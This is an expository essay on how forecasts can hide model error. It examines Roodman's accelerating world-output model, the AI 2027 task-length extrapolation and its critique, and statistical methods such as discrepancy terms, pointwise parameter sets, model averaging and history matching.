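The algebra for the black hole's mass, a single estimate, also applies to a trajectory's forecast for any given date. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a different kind of measurement or a model without the common assumption.

| | Right equations | Wrong equations |
|---|---|---|
| Wide spread | Thin data or real instability. The replay resembles the record if the draws are joint and the sampler works. Examples: the two ceilings, the Lorenz system. | A missing force or too many loose coefficients. A replay or a forecast of held-back data usually exposes it. Examples: the lake without outflow, the four-variable hare and lynx equations. |
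| Narrow spread | Enough data and a stable system. Errors on new data are about as large as the spread. Example: the lake with its outflow. | Confident error. Errors on new data are larger than the spread, but the ensemble itself gives no warning. Examples: the two-variable hare and lynx equations, models that share a false assumption. |

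## Two growth forecasts examined: world output and AI task length

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's equation predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking. But the reasoning behind their equation was serious. People copy one another's inventions, so a larger population may grow faster than a smaller one, whereas in exponential growth two villages that merge grow no faster than they did apart.

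The exponent $B$ was close to 1, which makes population inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. The world had 3.04 billion people in 1960, about 67 years before the predicted singularity. For 1980 the rule gives 4.3 billion, within 3 percent of the real figure of 4.4 billion, although population growth had been slowing since 1968. It gives 7.6 billion for 2000, when the real figure was 6.1 billion, and 26 billion for 2019, when the real figure was 7.6 billion.

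### Four parameters and 12,000 years

Roodman applied the same idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His preferred data series has 35 points. It starts in 10,000 BCE with \$1.6 billion (4 million people living on \$400 a year each) and ends in 2019 with \$73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars. The early figures are educated guesses, mainly about population, because most people lived near subsistence until about 1800.

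The model adds random shocks to von Foerster's equation:

$$dY = \left(s\,Y^{1+B} + \delta\,Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW$$

Here $Y$ is world output in billions of dollars and $dW$ is a random shock at each instant. Of the four parameters, $s$ sets how strongly output feeds back into growth, $B$ sets how fast the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, $\delta$ is a constant rate of gain or loss, such as wear and tear, and $\sigma$ is the size of the shocks. Dividing by $Y$ gives an average growth rate of $sY^B + \delta$. With the fitted values, this rate is about 0.016 percent a year in 10,000 BCE and 7.1 percent in 2019.

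The shock term has its odd shape for convenience. With shocks of this shape, $Y^{-B}$, which falls to zero as $Y$ goes to infinity, follows a random process that economists already use for interest rates. The process has an exact probability formula, so Roodman could calculate how probable each data point was given the one before it, and choose the parameters that made the whole series most probable. In a test on simulated histories with a known $B$, this method had almost no bias and a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for an older regression method.

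The estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. Starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the model's simulated futures.

Roodman ran the fitted model 20 times from 10,000 BCE, with the same parameters but different shocks. In one run, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not by 5000 CE. He then simulated 10,000 histories from the same starting point, drawing each history's parameters jointly from a normal distribution with the estimated covariance matrix. The real series runs mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories. Another 10,000 simulations started from 2019.

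### A margin of 16 years, and what it leaves out

Roodman gives the median explosion year a 95 percent margin of ±16 years. This margin measures uncertainty about the median, not the range of likely explosion years. Even with the parameters fixed at their best estimates, the shocks alone spread the middle 95 percent of explosion years from about 2038 to 2062.

The same calculation from 10,000 BCE gives a range from about 2400 BCE to 9000 CE. This range is much wider in years than the one from 2019, but the two are similar in relative terms, since in both the slow end takes a little over twice as long as the fast end. The 2019 range is narrow in years only because the fitted economy is already growing so fast that little time remains.

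Changing the data moves the date more than the margin would lead us to expect. The table shows seven of Roodman's fits, all projected from 2019. The last two columns give p-values for the two quantile tests, which check whether the observations' percentiles are evenly spread and whether they are independent.

| Data fitted | $B$ (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) | Even spread | Independence |
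|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 0.49 | 0.007 |
| Same, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 0.005 | under 0.001 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| Same, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) | 0.80 | under 0.001 |
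| World output per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| French output per person | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 (43) | 0.43 | 0.05 |

Using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 delays the predicted explosion by 26 years. Roodman prefers the ten-yearly figures because short-term fluctuations in the yearly ones may lower $B$. That is a reasonable argument, but the margin of ±16 years doesn't account for the possibility that it is wrong. Errors in the ancient figures matter less. Dividing or multiplying the oldest ones by 2.7, with smaller adjustments for later dates, moves the median only to 2050 or 2043.

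Roodman's forecast depends a good deal on where the data end. When he used data only through 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. When he added the next nineteen years, it moved to 2047.

The reason is a gap between the model's present growth rate and the real one. Without shocks, and ignoring the tiny $\delta$, the time left before the singularity is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{B\,g}$$

where $g$ is the current growth rate. The model takes $g$ from the size of the economy, not from recent growth. Its 7.1 percent for 2019 leaves 25 years. World output actually grew by 2.9 percent that year and by about 3.5 percent a year over the previous nine. With $g$ at 3.5 percent the formula gives 52 years, and with 2 percent, roughly the rate in the richest economies, it gives 91.

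Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Roodman's, made a similar correction in the full model. Setting present growth to 3.5 percent moved the median date for the first year of 30 percent growth from 2043 to about 2075, and setting it to 2 percent moved the date to 2110 or later. He warned that this could overcorrect if growth in recent decades has been unusually slow. But anyone using the 2047 date has to believe either that growth is about to double or that the slowdown is a chance event that the forecast can leave out.

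The population fit gives a much later date with almost the same $B$ because its present growth rate, 1.2 percent, is about right.

### Replays that go wrong

The models of output per person have the clearest faults. In Roodman's median replay from 10,000 BCE, output per person becomes infinite by about 6800 BCE for the world and 6700 BCE for France. Although the world model is one of the worst at describing the past, it gives the most precise forecast in the table. Run forward from 2019, it predicts infinite output per person in 2028, with a standard error of five years.

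The model fails in the opposite direction on the million-year series. When fitted with yearly data after 1950, it gives a 98 percent chance that humanity never takes off, and 98 of 99 plotted replays dwindle away. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, and that only a lucky species would be around to study its own growth. He also suggests that the model may be too simple, because it uses one set of parameters for the time before and after language and has no way to keep population in balance with food. The second explanation is easier to believe, because even the replays that survive look unlike the historical record.

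The preferred fit does better, but it fails the independence test. In a stricter check, Roodman refitted the model before each data point from 1600 to 2019, using only earlier data, and found where the next observation landed in the predicted distribution. The model underpredicted the industrial revolution, with world output in 1820 at the 95th percentile and the figures for 1870 and 1913 also above the 90th. It overpredicted recent growth, as the four observations since 1990 were all low in their predicted distributions. If the model were right, three consecutive observations above the 90th percentile would occur anywhere among the 14 points in only about 1 percent of histories.

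The model also gets the size of the shocks wrong. In the preferred fit, a typical one-year shock is about 0.5 percent of output in 10,000 BCE and 10 percent in 2019, but yearly growth has stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent since 1950. The fit to yearly data lowers the 2019 shock to 4.6 percent, but actual growth varies by only about 1.5 percentage points from year to year. That mismatch is probably part of why this fit fails the test of even spread. Roodman acknowledges that tying the size of the shocks to $B$, which makes the exact formula possible, may misstate how random history has been.

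Despite these faults, the model keeps the real series near the middle of its 10,000 replays. This is weak evidence for the model, because the 35 points on that chart are not independent. A simulated history that takes off early is ahead of the median at almost every later date, so its position in one century largely determines its position in the next. The whole record is therefore closer to a single draw, which would land in the middle fifth one time in five by chance. The chance was higher here because the parameters were fitted to this same series. The percentiles of successive observations are more informative, since each prediction starts from the latest data, and the model fails on those.

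### From explosion to collapse

Roodman also built a larger model without random shocks, to see whether the acceleration has a basis in economic theory. Output depends on technology, capital, population, skills and natural resources, and part of it is reinvested in every input except resources, which stay fixed. Technology differs from the other inputs because any number of people can use an idea at once. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, and making technology twice as good as well quadruples it. The extra output allows more investment, including in research, so growth speeds up.

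This model is extremely sensitive to its starting point. If population starts at 1 and technology, capital and skills each start at 0.03117, the economy stagnates for thousands of years and then explodes around 1800. If those last three start 0.3 percent lower, at 0.03107, the economy never escapes poverty.

Roodman removed the infinity by also letting natural resources renew themselves by 0.1 percent a year and letting production use them up. At first, production is so small that resources grow, which brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. As output shoots up, it exhausts the resources and then falls to zero.

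Like the ceiling in the logistic equation, the depletion term has little visible effect on the early record but determines how the simulation ends. Roodman doesn't present the collapse as a forecast, because the model's fixed coefficients can't represent how people would respond to shortages. The simulation shows that accelerating growth in the past is compatible with very different outcomes, and that the simpler model reaches infinity because it leaves out constraints such as depletion.

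This is close to Roodman's own reading. The essay treats infinity as a sign that the model is outside the range where it works, and concludes that the human economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests. The economy could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it could crash.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described the same long record differently, as a sum of exponential growth modes. Hunting, farming and industry each grew at a roughly constant rate, and each new mode was much faster than the last. If the pattern continued, the next mode would double the economy in a matter of days. Roodman points out that a long enough series of such jumps also ends in a singularity, even though growth within each mode is exponential.

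Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned in 2020 whether the record shows continuous acceleration. He argued that the early population figures are too uncertain to distinguish a smooth curve from long periods of slow growth with a few transitions between them. Economic historians usually describe the second pattern. Farming societies could accumulate land, tools and animals as foragers could not, and industrial societies had fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. When Garfinkel fitted population data up to 1700, the interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. He gave this result little weight because the data were so poor.

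Roodman replied that much of Garfinkel's case was against an exponent of exactly 1, whereas any positive exponent leads to a singularity. He also objected that most of the debate lacked an explicit model of the errors. Without one, any curve can be said to fit, because whatever it misses can be treated as error, and there is no way to tell which interpretation fits the data better. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and cited his own model's trouble with 1820 as evidence.

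The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth reading with an argument about compound growth, which Roodman's population table supports. In the table, population grew 3.6-fold between the years 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 1,800-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but it grew only 42-fold. Growth must therefore have been slower earlier on, unless the early figures are badly wrong.

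This argument also depends heavily on the starting date. In the table, population rises only from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. It then grows by about 0.06 percent a year until 1000 BCE, by 0.12 percent for the next thousand years, and by 0.08 percent from year 1 to 1700. A constant rate of 0.07 percent from 5000 BCE onward stays within a factor of two of every estimate up to 1700. So the acceleration before 1700 comes mostly from one step, around the time farming spread, which is what a jump between modes would look like. Much of the evidence for an exponent fitted to the whole series therefore comes from two transitions, too few to show whether they belong to a smooth law.

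Davidson objects that the feedback loop behind the acceleration has stopped working. For most of history, more output meant more food, more people and more inventors, who raised output further. That loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Economic models in which new ideas get harder to find, so the number of researchers has to keep growing, can explain both the earlier acceleration and the steady growth since. Davidson thinks these models are a better guide to the future unless something restores the loop. AI systems that do research could restore it, because a richer economy can build more of them. But Roodman's model can't predict when that will happen, because its equations assume that the loop has been working all along.

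This is the strongest of the objections because it identifies a link that no longer holds. It is also consistent with the two main forecasting failures, the failure of von Foerster's forecast after 1968 and the overprediction of recent output growth.

### AI 2027 and the shrinking doubling time

A newer forecast uses nearly the same curve. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems overtake the best human programmers in March 2027. One of the models behind it extrapolates measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system can complete with a given success rate, which is 80 percent in this case.

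In the model's "superexponential" version, each doubling of task length takes a fixed fraction $q$ less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time $T$, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$T + T(1-q) + T(1-q)^2 + \dots = \frac{T}{q}$$

With $T$ at six months, infinity arrives after 5 years if $q$ is 0.10 and after 10 years if $q$ is 0.05. Starting from tasks of 15 minutes, the task lengths are:

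| Years from start | $q = 0$ | $q = 0.05$ | $q = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 hour | 1.04 hours | 1.09 hours |
| 2 | 4 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 | 16 hours | 31 hours | 104 hours |
| 4 | 64 hours | 250 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 5 | 256 hours | 2,900 hours | infinite |

After one year the three versions differ by less than a tenth, which is too little for any measurement of this kind to detect. A $q$ of 0.10 corresponds to a $B$ of 0.15 in the world output model.

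The AI 2027 forecast sets $q$ at 0.10 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, which puts the singularity less than four years after the starting point in 2025. It gives this superexponential version a probability of about 40 percent and an exponential version about the same. The forecast follows the curve only until it reaches the task length at which the forecasters thought AI would match the best programmers. Eli Lifland put that threshold at ten years of work and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. Because the superexponential curve steepens as it approaches the singularity, their disagreement shifts the date by only about eight months, compared with more than two years on the exponential curve.

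In a long critique published in June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that the singularity's date doesn't depend on the starting task length, so a system limited to tasks of a few nanoseconds would reach infinite task length on the same day. The forecasters had drawn many parameters from distributions but fixed both $q$ and the starting length, so the ensemble left out the uncertainty in $q$, the coefficient that mattered most. Both main versions also included an extra speed-up from AI helping with AI research, which made even the "exponential" one accelerate. Run backward, that part of the model implied a much larger speed-up since 2022 than the 3 to 30 percent that Jurkovic had estimated.

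With the speed-up included, the superexponential curve at its central parameter values fitted METR's past measurements badly. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite task length by 2030 and the other a task length of a few months. Six curves, each with some plausible argument for trusting or ignoring particular points, gave forecasts for AI programmers that match the best humans ranging from less than a year away to never.

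One reason the forecasters gave for the acceleration was that going from week-long tasks to year-long tasks might take fewer new skills than going from hour-long tasks to week-long ones. In titotal's view the opposite is at least as likely, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. Neither side had measurements of how difficulty changes with task length, and neither argument leads to a value of 10 percent.

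Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a \$500 bounty for finding the mistakes and agreed to correct several of them. They maintained that such AI by 2027 was a serious possibility and that their forecast was still the best available. They also preferred a second model, in which task length matters less and the forecasters estimate several remaining obstacles separately. titotal answered that this only replaced an extrapolation with a longer list of guesses. titotal was right about the narrow question of the curve, and the revised model partly reflects this criticism by giving $q$ a range of values. Lifland's median in the preferred version moved about two years later, to 2030, and Kokotajlo's own estimate moved to 2028.

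The forecast was too narrow because it left out uncertainty in $q$, but a wider one still includes 2027 alongside much later years, so the critique doesn't show that the early dates are wrong. The team rebuilt its model at the end of 2025, which moved the predicted date for the full automation of programming a few years later. In 2026 it moved its estimates partway back as measured task lengths kept rising quickly.

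Measuring task length has become harder as the tasks get longer. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could complete half of the tasks that take people about 14.5 hours. The 95 percent interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, which is four doublings, or two years of progress at one doubling every six months.

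## Ways to put model error into the forecast

Roodman's margin of 16 years allowed for errors in four coefficients but not in the equation itself. A forecaster who suspects the equation is wrong can add a correction to its output, make part of it flexible, widen the range of its parameters, or run rival equations alongside it. These methods usually widen the spread of forecasts. Knowing what cannot happen, or taking well-chosen new measurements, can narrow it again.

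### A correction for the gap between model and reality

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to fit a model while allowing for its faults. It treats each observation as the sum of three parts:

$$y_i = g(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $g$ is the model's output with parameters $\theta$ under conditions $x_i$, such as a date or a temperature, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement error. The discrepancy $\delta$ is the gap between the model and reality. Nobody knows its shape in advance, so the method estimates it together with the parameters. The prior for $\delta$ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. A common choice has an average of zero and the covariance

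$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\delta(x), \delta(x')\big) = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the gap and $\ell$ is the distance over which it changes noticeably. Close to the data, the estimated gap follows the residuals. Far from the data, it returns to zero, with a standard deviation of $s$. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding the term when the residuals of a fitted model form a smooth or correlated pattern.

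Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tested the idea on an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work. Without friction, the work would be $0.65\,x$. With friction, it is

$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1 + x/20}$$

The modeller forgets friction and fits the straight line $y = \beta x$. The true value of $\beta$ is 0.65, the machine's efficiency at very low effort. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives these estimates without a discrepancy term, with standard errors in brackets:

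| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With 91 observations at the higher efforts, the estimate is 17 standard errors too low.

Adding a discrepancy term made the posterior for $\beta$ much wider, and extra data no longer narrowed it around a wrong value, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were accurate and improved with more observations. At an effort of 6, beyond the data's upper limit of 4, more observations didn't help. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) also describes the method as unstable for estimating parameters but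 more robust for predicting the real system's behavior.

This is because the term makes $\beta$ unidentifiable. For any $\beta$, a gap equal to the true output minus $\beta x$ gives a perfect fit. With unlimited data, we would know the machine's output at every effort up to 4, but not how to divide that output between the line and the gap. The forecast for higher efforts depends on that division.

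Finding the true $\beta$ would not be enough either. The best-fitting line through data up to an effort of 4 overestimates the work at an effort of 6 by 13 percent. A line with the true slope of 0.65 and no correction for friction overestimates it by 30 percent, because the fitted slope partly offset the missing friction.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true $\beta$ only after they built some physics into the prior. Friction causes no loss at zero effort, so the gap between the model and reality must start at zero with zero slope, and it must be growing more negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. Forecasting beyond the data also requires knowing how the gap behaves there, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

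The estimate can depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about model error. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) estimates gravity, whose true value in the example is 10, from one second of a ball's fall, using a model without air resistance. Choosing the value that brings the model closest to the ball's real path gives 7.4. Assuming that the gap between the model and the real path averages zero over the whole second gives 7.8. Assuming that it averages zero over the first half second, when the ball is slow and meets little resistance, gives 8.9. Assuming an average gap of 0.374 metres gives exactly 10, but the modeller would need to know the true value already to choose that number.

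Rougher knowledge can also help. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*, written for physicists, builds the Gaussian process from a qualitative idea of where a theory works well. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) uses information from similar systems. Across ten simulated systems, sharing information about the model error and the parameters cut parameter uncertainty by 70 percent on average. Sharing helps only to the extent that the systems are alike.

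Model error is especially hard to allow for in forecasts over time, because a gap that depends on the date always has to be extrapolated. For the population whose slowing growth looked exponential for 20 years, the fitted curve was never more than 3.5 percent off in that time. A forecaster who sets $s$ from those years will therefore allow for an error of a few percent in year 50, when the curve is more than double the true population.

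### A flexible term inside the equations

A modeller who knows which part of the equations is doubtful can replace just that part. Browning and colleagues did this for their simulated cells by writing growth as

$$\frac{du}{dt} = r\,u\,f\!\left(\frac{u}{K}\right)$$

and estimating the crowding function $f$ instead of choosing a formula for it. They fixed $f$ at 1 in an empty dish and 0 in a full one, and used a Gaussian process for the ten values in between. Its average is the straight line of the logistic equation, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at half capacity.

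The crowding function depends on density, which gives it an advantage over a correction that depends on the date. If a growing population has already passed through a range of densities, the function learned there still applies when the population returns to that range.

The scratched dishes, for which the logistic equation gave narrow intervals around wrong growth rates, now gave these estimates of the true rate of 1:

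| Measurements at each time | Estimated $r$, 40% cleared | Estimated $r$, 20% cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.927 (0.772–1.119) | 0.878 (0.750–1.165) |
| 50 | 0.921 (0.825–1.023) | 1.002 (0.891–1.121) |
| 200 | 0.998 (0.909–1.054) | 1.042 (0.952–1.112) |

Every interval contains 1. In the first dish, the interval is 7 times as wide as the logistic one with 5 measurements and 16 times as wide with 200. Increasing the measurements from 5 to 200 made it only 2.4 times narrower, while the logistic interval became almost 6 times narrower. It is right for the interval to narrow more slowly, because measurements of average density can't show where in the dish the cells are, however many are taken.

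The remaining width depends on the prior. At half capacity, the crowding function of the unscratched cells, which have an exponent of 2, is 1.25 standard deviations from the prior's average. For cells with an exponent of 4, it would be 2.2 standard deviations away, and the prior would pull the estimates harder toward the logistic equation. In the dish that started half full, the estimated function at low densities came mostly from the prior because the data contained no low densities.

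The function also compensates for any other errors. In the scratched dishes, it makes up for the uneven spacing of the cells, so its shape differs from dish to dish. A forecaster who used the function from one dish to predict another with a wider scratch would again be using the wrong equations.

Browning and colleagues also let the rate of spread vary over time for the cells that needed a few days to settle. This recovered the growth rate and the final rate of spread, which the constant-rate model had both got wrong. For a forecast, though, a time-varying rate has the same weakness as a correction that depends on the date, because its values after the last measurement can come only from the prior or from an assumption that the rate stays constant.

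### Parameters that cover the model's errors

Swinburne and Perez leave the equations alone and widen the distribution of the parameters. Their method, pointwise optimal parameter sets (POPS), looks for parameters that reproduce one training point exactly and, among those, picks the set that fits all the other points best. It repeats this for every point. If the model's output is a weighted sum $\theta \cdot F$ of known features $F$, there is a formula:

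$$\theta_i = \theta^* + \frac{r_i}{h_i}\,A\,F_i, \qquad h_i = F_i^{\mathsf T} A\,F_i$$

where $\theta^*$ is the ordinary best fit, $r_i$ is its residual at point $i$, and $A$ is the inverse of the average of $FF^{\mathsf T}$ over the data. Multiplying $\theta_i$ by $F_i$ gives the old prediction plus $r_i$, which is the observed value.

When data have almost no noise, an ensemble gives a probability close to zero to any observation that none of its parameter sets reproduces, and so it scores very badly. To avoid this, the parameter distribution has to include values that reproduce each observation, even though no single parameter set reproduces them all.

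For the machine with friction, an exact measurement at an effort of 0.1 lies on a line with a slope of 0.647, and one at an effort of 4 lies on a line with a slope of 0.542. POPS keeps that whole range of slopes however many measurements there are, while the ordinary posterior narrows to a slope of 0.565. Between efforts of 0.1 and 4, the POPS lines always enclose the true output. At an effort of 6, they predict between 3.25 and 3.88 units of work but the machine delivers 3.00, so covering the errors in the training data does not guarantee covering larger errors elsewhere.

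In practice, Swinburne and Perez draw parameters evenly from the smallest box that contains all the pointwise sets. They tested this on a 1,596-parameter model of the forces between tungsten atoms, fitted to quantum calculations. As the training data grew, the share of new test points outside the predicted range fell from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. The predicted average error was only 23 percent larger than the real one, so the low share wasn't just a result of overly wide ranges.

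Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, used the same parameter spread in simulations of tungsten's crystal structures and defects. The simulated ranges contained the result of direct quantum calculations in every test case but were slightly too wide.

A test by an outside researcher was less favourable to POPS. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (Kermode, 2026) compared POPS on silicon with a method that leaves out each group of atoms in turn, records how far the coefficients move, and scales the result to match errors on held-out data. The two methods did about equally well on properties such as stiffness and surface energy. For the forces on single atoms, POPS regions meant to cover 90 percent of cases covered 95 percent with one model and 84 percent with the other.

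The rival method failed on crystal defects. Every defect in its training data came from a hot, vibrating crystal, but the test used atoms at rest. The smaller model predicted that removing an atom would take 2.8 electronvolts, but the reference value was 3.7. Leaving out one hot crystal at a time can't reveal an error that all of them share. Kermode then estimated this error from the training data and added it as a discrepancy term, which brought the coverage close to its target. Since Kermode devised the term after seeing the failures, it still needs to be tested on new material.

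Most of these tests concern fixed properties of a material, not long runs. *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026) applies POPS parameters to the timing of rare events in molecular simulations, which is closer to forecasting. POPS would work poorly in ecology or epidemiology, where data are noisy. If a population's first yearly count is 20 percent too high, matching it exactly takes a growth rate 18 percentage points above the true rate, and that noise would enter the ensemble as model error.

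### Several models and their weights

If a forecaster has several plausible sets of equations, the ensemble can include all of them. For each run, the computer picks a model at random according to its weight, draws that model's parameters jointly, and runs it. The variance of the forecast then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = \sum_k w_k \left[\,\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2\,\right]$$

where $F$ is the forecast, model $k$ has weight $w_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the weighted mean. The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty within a model, and the second is the disagreement between models.

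Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its evidence, the probability it gave to the data before the fit. Yantovski-Barth and colleagues explain that differences in log evidence grow in proportion to the amount of data, so one model can end up with nearly all the weight. If a model's log evidence is higher than its rival's by 0.01 per data point, it gets about 2.7 times the weight after 100 points and 22,000 times after 1,000. The disagreement between models then adds almost nothing to the variance, even though the favoured model may only be the least bad of several wrong ones. In their work on the black hole, the evidence strongly favoured different models depending on how detailed the observation was.

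Another method, stacking, chooses the weights that best predict held-out data. This makes sense for forecasts under familiar conditions. But Yantovski-Barth and colleagues point out that it also favors models in which one error compensates for another, which can fail when conditions change.

Models that use the same outside information received equal weights. For the three models that infer the distribution of stars from the motion of the gas, the combined observations gave a mass of about 95 million suns, with an uncertainty of roughly 5 percent from noise and 20 percent from the choice of model.

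An equally weighted average depends on which models someone chose to include. If three versions of one epidemic model each forecast 100 deaths and an unrelated model forecasts 200, the average is 125. Counting the three versions as one model raises it to 150. Grouping similar models before weighting them reduces this problem, but no weighting can correct a wrong assumption that every model shares.

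### Ruling out runs

Forecasters often know facts that aren't built into their models. For example, fish stocks can't be negative, and an epidemic can't infect more people than there are. Discarding the simulations that violate such facts can remove a good part of an ensemble.

One systematic version, history matching, discards parameters whose output is too far from past measurements. The documentation of a software package, mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of model discrepancy, gives a measure of implausibility. For a single measurement $z$, it is

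$$I(\theta) = \frac{\big(z - g(\theta)\big)^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the measurement error and $\sigma_\delta$ is the typical model error. With several measurements, the modeller uses the largest value. A common cutoff is 9, or three standard deviations. Suppose an oil well produced 100 barrels on some day, give or take 5, and a run gives 130. Without an allowance for model error, $I$ is 36 and the run goes. With a model error of 10 barrels, $I$ is 7.2 and the run stays.

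If no parameter values fit the data within the tolerance, then the model, the data or the tolerance is wrong. A modeller who raises the tolerance until some values fit ignores that warning.

Critics object that such filtering can hide a wrong model. Suppose the hydrologist runs the model without outflow for 400 weeks from the average level and discards every run that strays more than 20 centimetres from it, because the lake has not done so for centuries. About 37 percent of runs survive, and the 95 percent range at the end shrinks from 40 centimetres either side of the average to about 16. The forecast now looks much more reasonable, although the correct range is 4.5 centimetres and the equation still contains nothing that pulls the level back.

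The filter itself is legitimate, because the fact about the lake is true. The mistake is to forget the discarded runs. If $C$ is the known fact and $M$ a model, then

$$P(M \mid C) \propto P(M)\,P(C \mid M)$$

and $P(C \mid M)$ is the share of runs that survive. It is 0.37 without the outflow and practically 1 with it, so each use of the filter should also lower the weight of the faulty model. A forecaster who reports the share lets readers make that adjustment.

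The objection is stronger when the runs are impossible because the equation has broken down. In the example of growth that may reach infinity, a quarter of the draws had done so by year 200. Discarding them lowers the median for that year from about 9,500 to about 2,200. Since nothing real becomes infinite, these draws show that the equation lacks a limit, but they are no evidence that growth will be slow. The forecaster should add a limit and treat its size as uncertain.

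Limits on the parameters need similar care. Rosso and Mayo (2025), in *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference*, warn that overly restrictive priors may exclude plausible values. A limit based on physics or a separate measurement is safer than one set because a result seemed surprising.

### Measurements chosen for the forecast

New data narrow a forecast only if they bear on the combination of parameters that it depends on. For small errors, a measurement $m$ with error variance $\sigma_m^2$ reduces the variance of a forecast $F$ by

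$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F, m)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(m) + \sigma_m^2}$$

An existing ensemble is enough to compute every term in this formula except $\sigma_m^2$. For each run, the forecaster records the value the proposed measurement would have given and compares it with that run's forecast.

In the earlier example where disease stops all births, the forecast depends on the death rate alone, and its 95 percent range after 50 years is a factor of 7.1 either way. More counts from before the disease would improve the estimate of births minus deaths, but even a perfect estimate of that difference would shrink the range only to a factor of 6.9. Tagging animals to measure the death rate directly, with the same standard error of 0.02 as the fit, would shrink it to a factor of 4.

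The formula relies on the equations being right. When they may be wrong, the best measurements are those for which rival models make different predictions, or that are taken under the conditions of the forecast. For example, a biologist who wants to predict how thinly spread cells grow would measure growth in a thinly seeded dish.

Good data can also make a wrong assumption harmless. The false brightness pattern of the gas raised three estimates of the black hole's mass by 22 to 66 percent in the less detailed observation, but shifted them by at most about 3 percent in the more detailed one, a change indistinguishable from zero. Yantovski-Barth and colleagues explain that the sharper observation separates the pull of the black hole from that of the stars around it, so adjusting the balance between the two can no longer compensate for the wrong gas pattern.

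### What to report

Forecasters should state how far ahead the model has beaten a simple benchmark on data not used to fit it. If the forecast goes further than that, or into conditions outside the record, they should say so. They should also provide the parameter uncertainty as joint draws, or at least as a full covariance matrix.

The forecaster should also list every set of equations tried, including rejected ones, and show their forecasts separately before any averaging. With these, the forecaster should report any discarded runs, the reason for discarding them, the share of runs kept, the tests the model failed, and the size of any discrepancy term and the evidence for it.

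Roodman's essay includes much of this information, such as how much the median explosion year changes with the choice of data and which test the preferred fit fails. None of it appears in the short forecast "2047, give or take 16 years".
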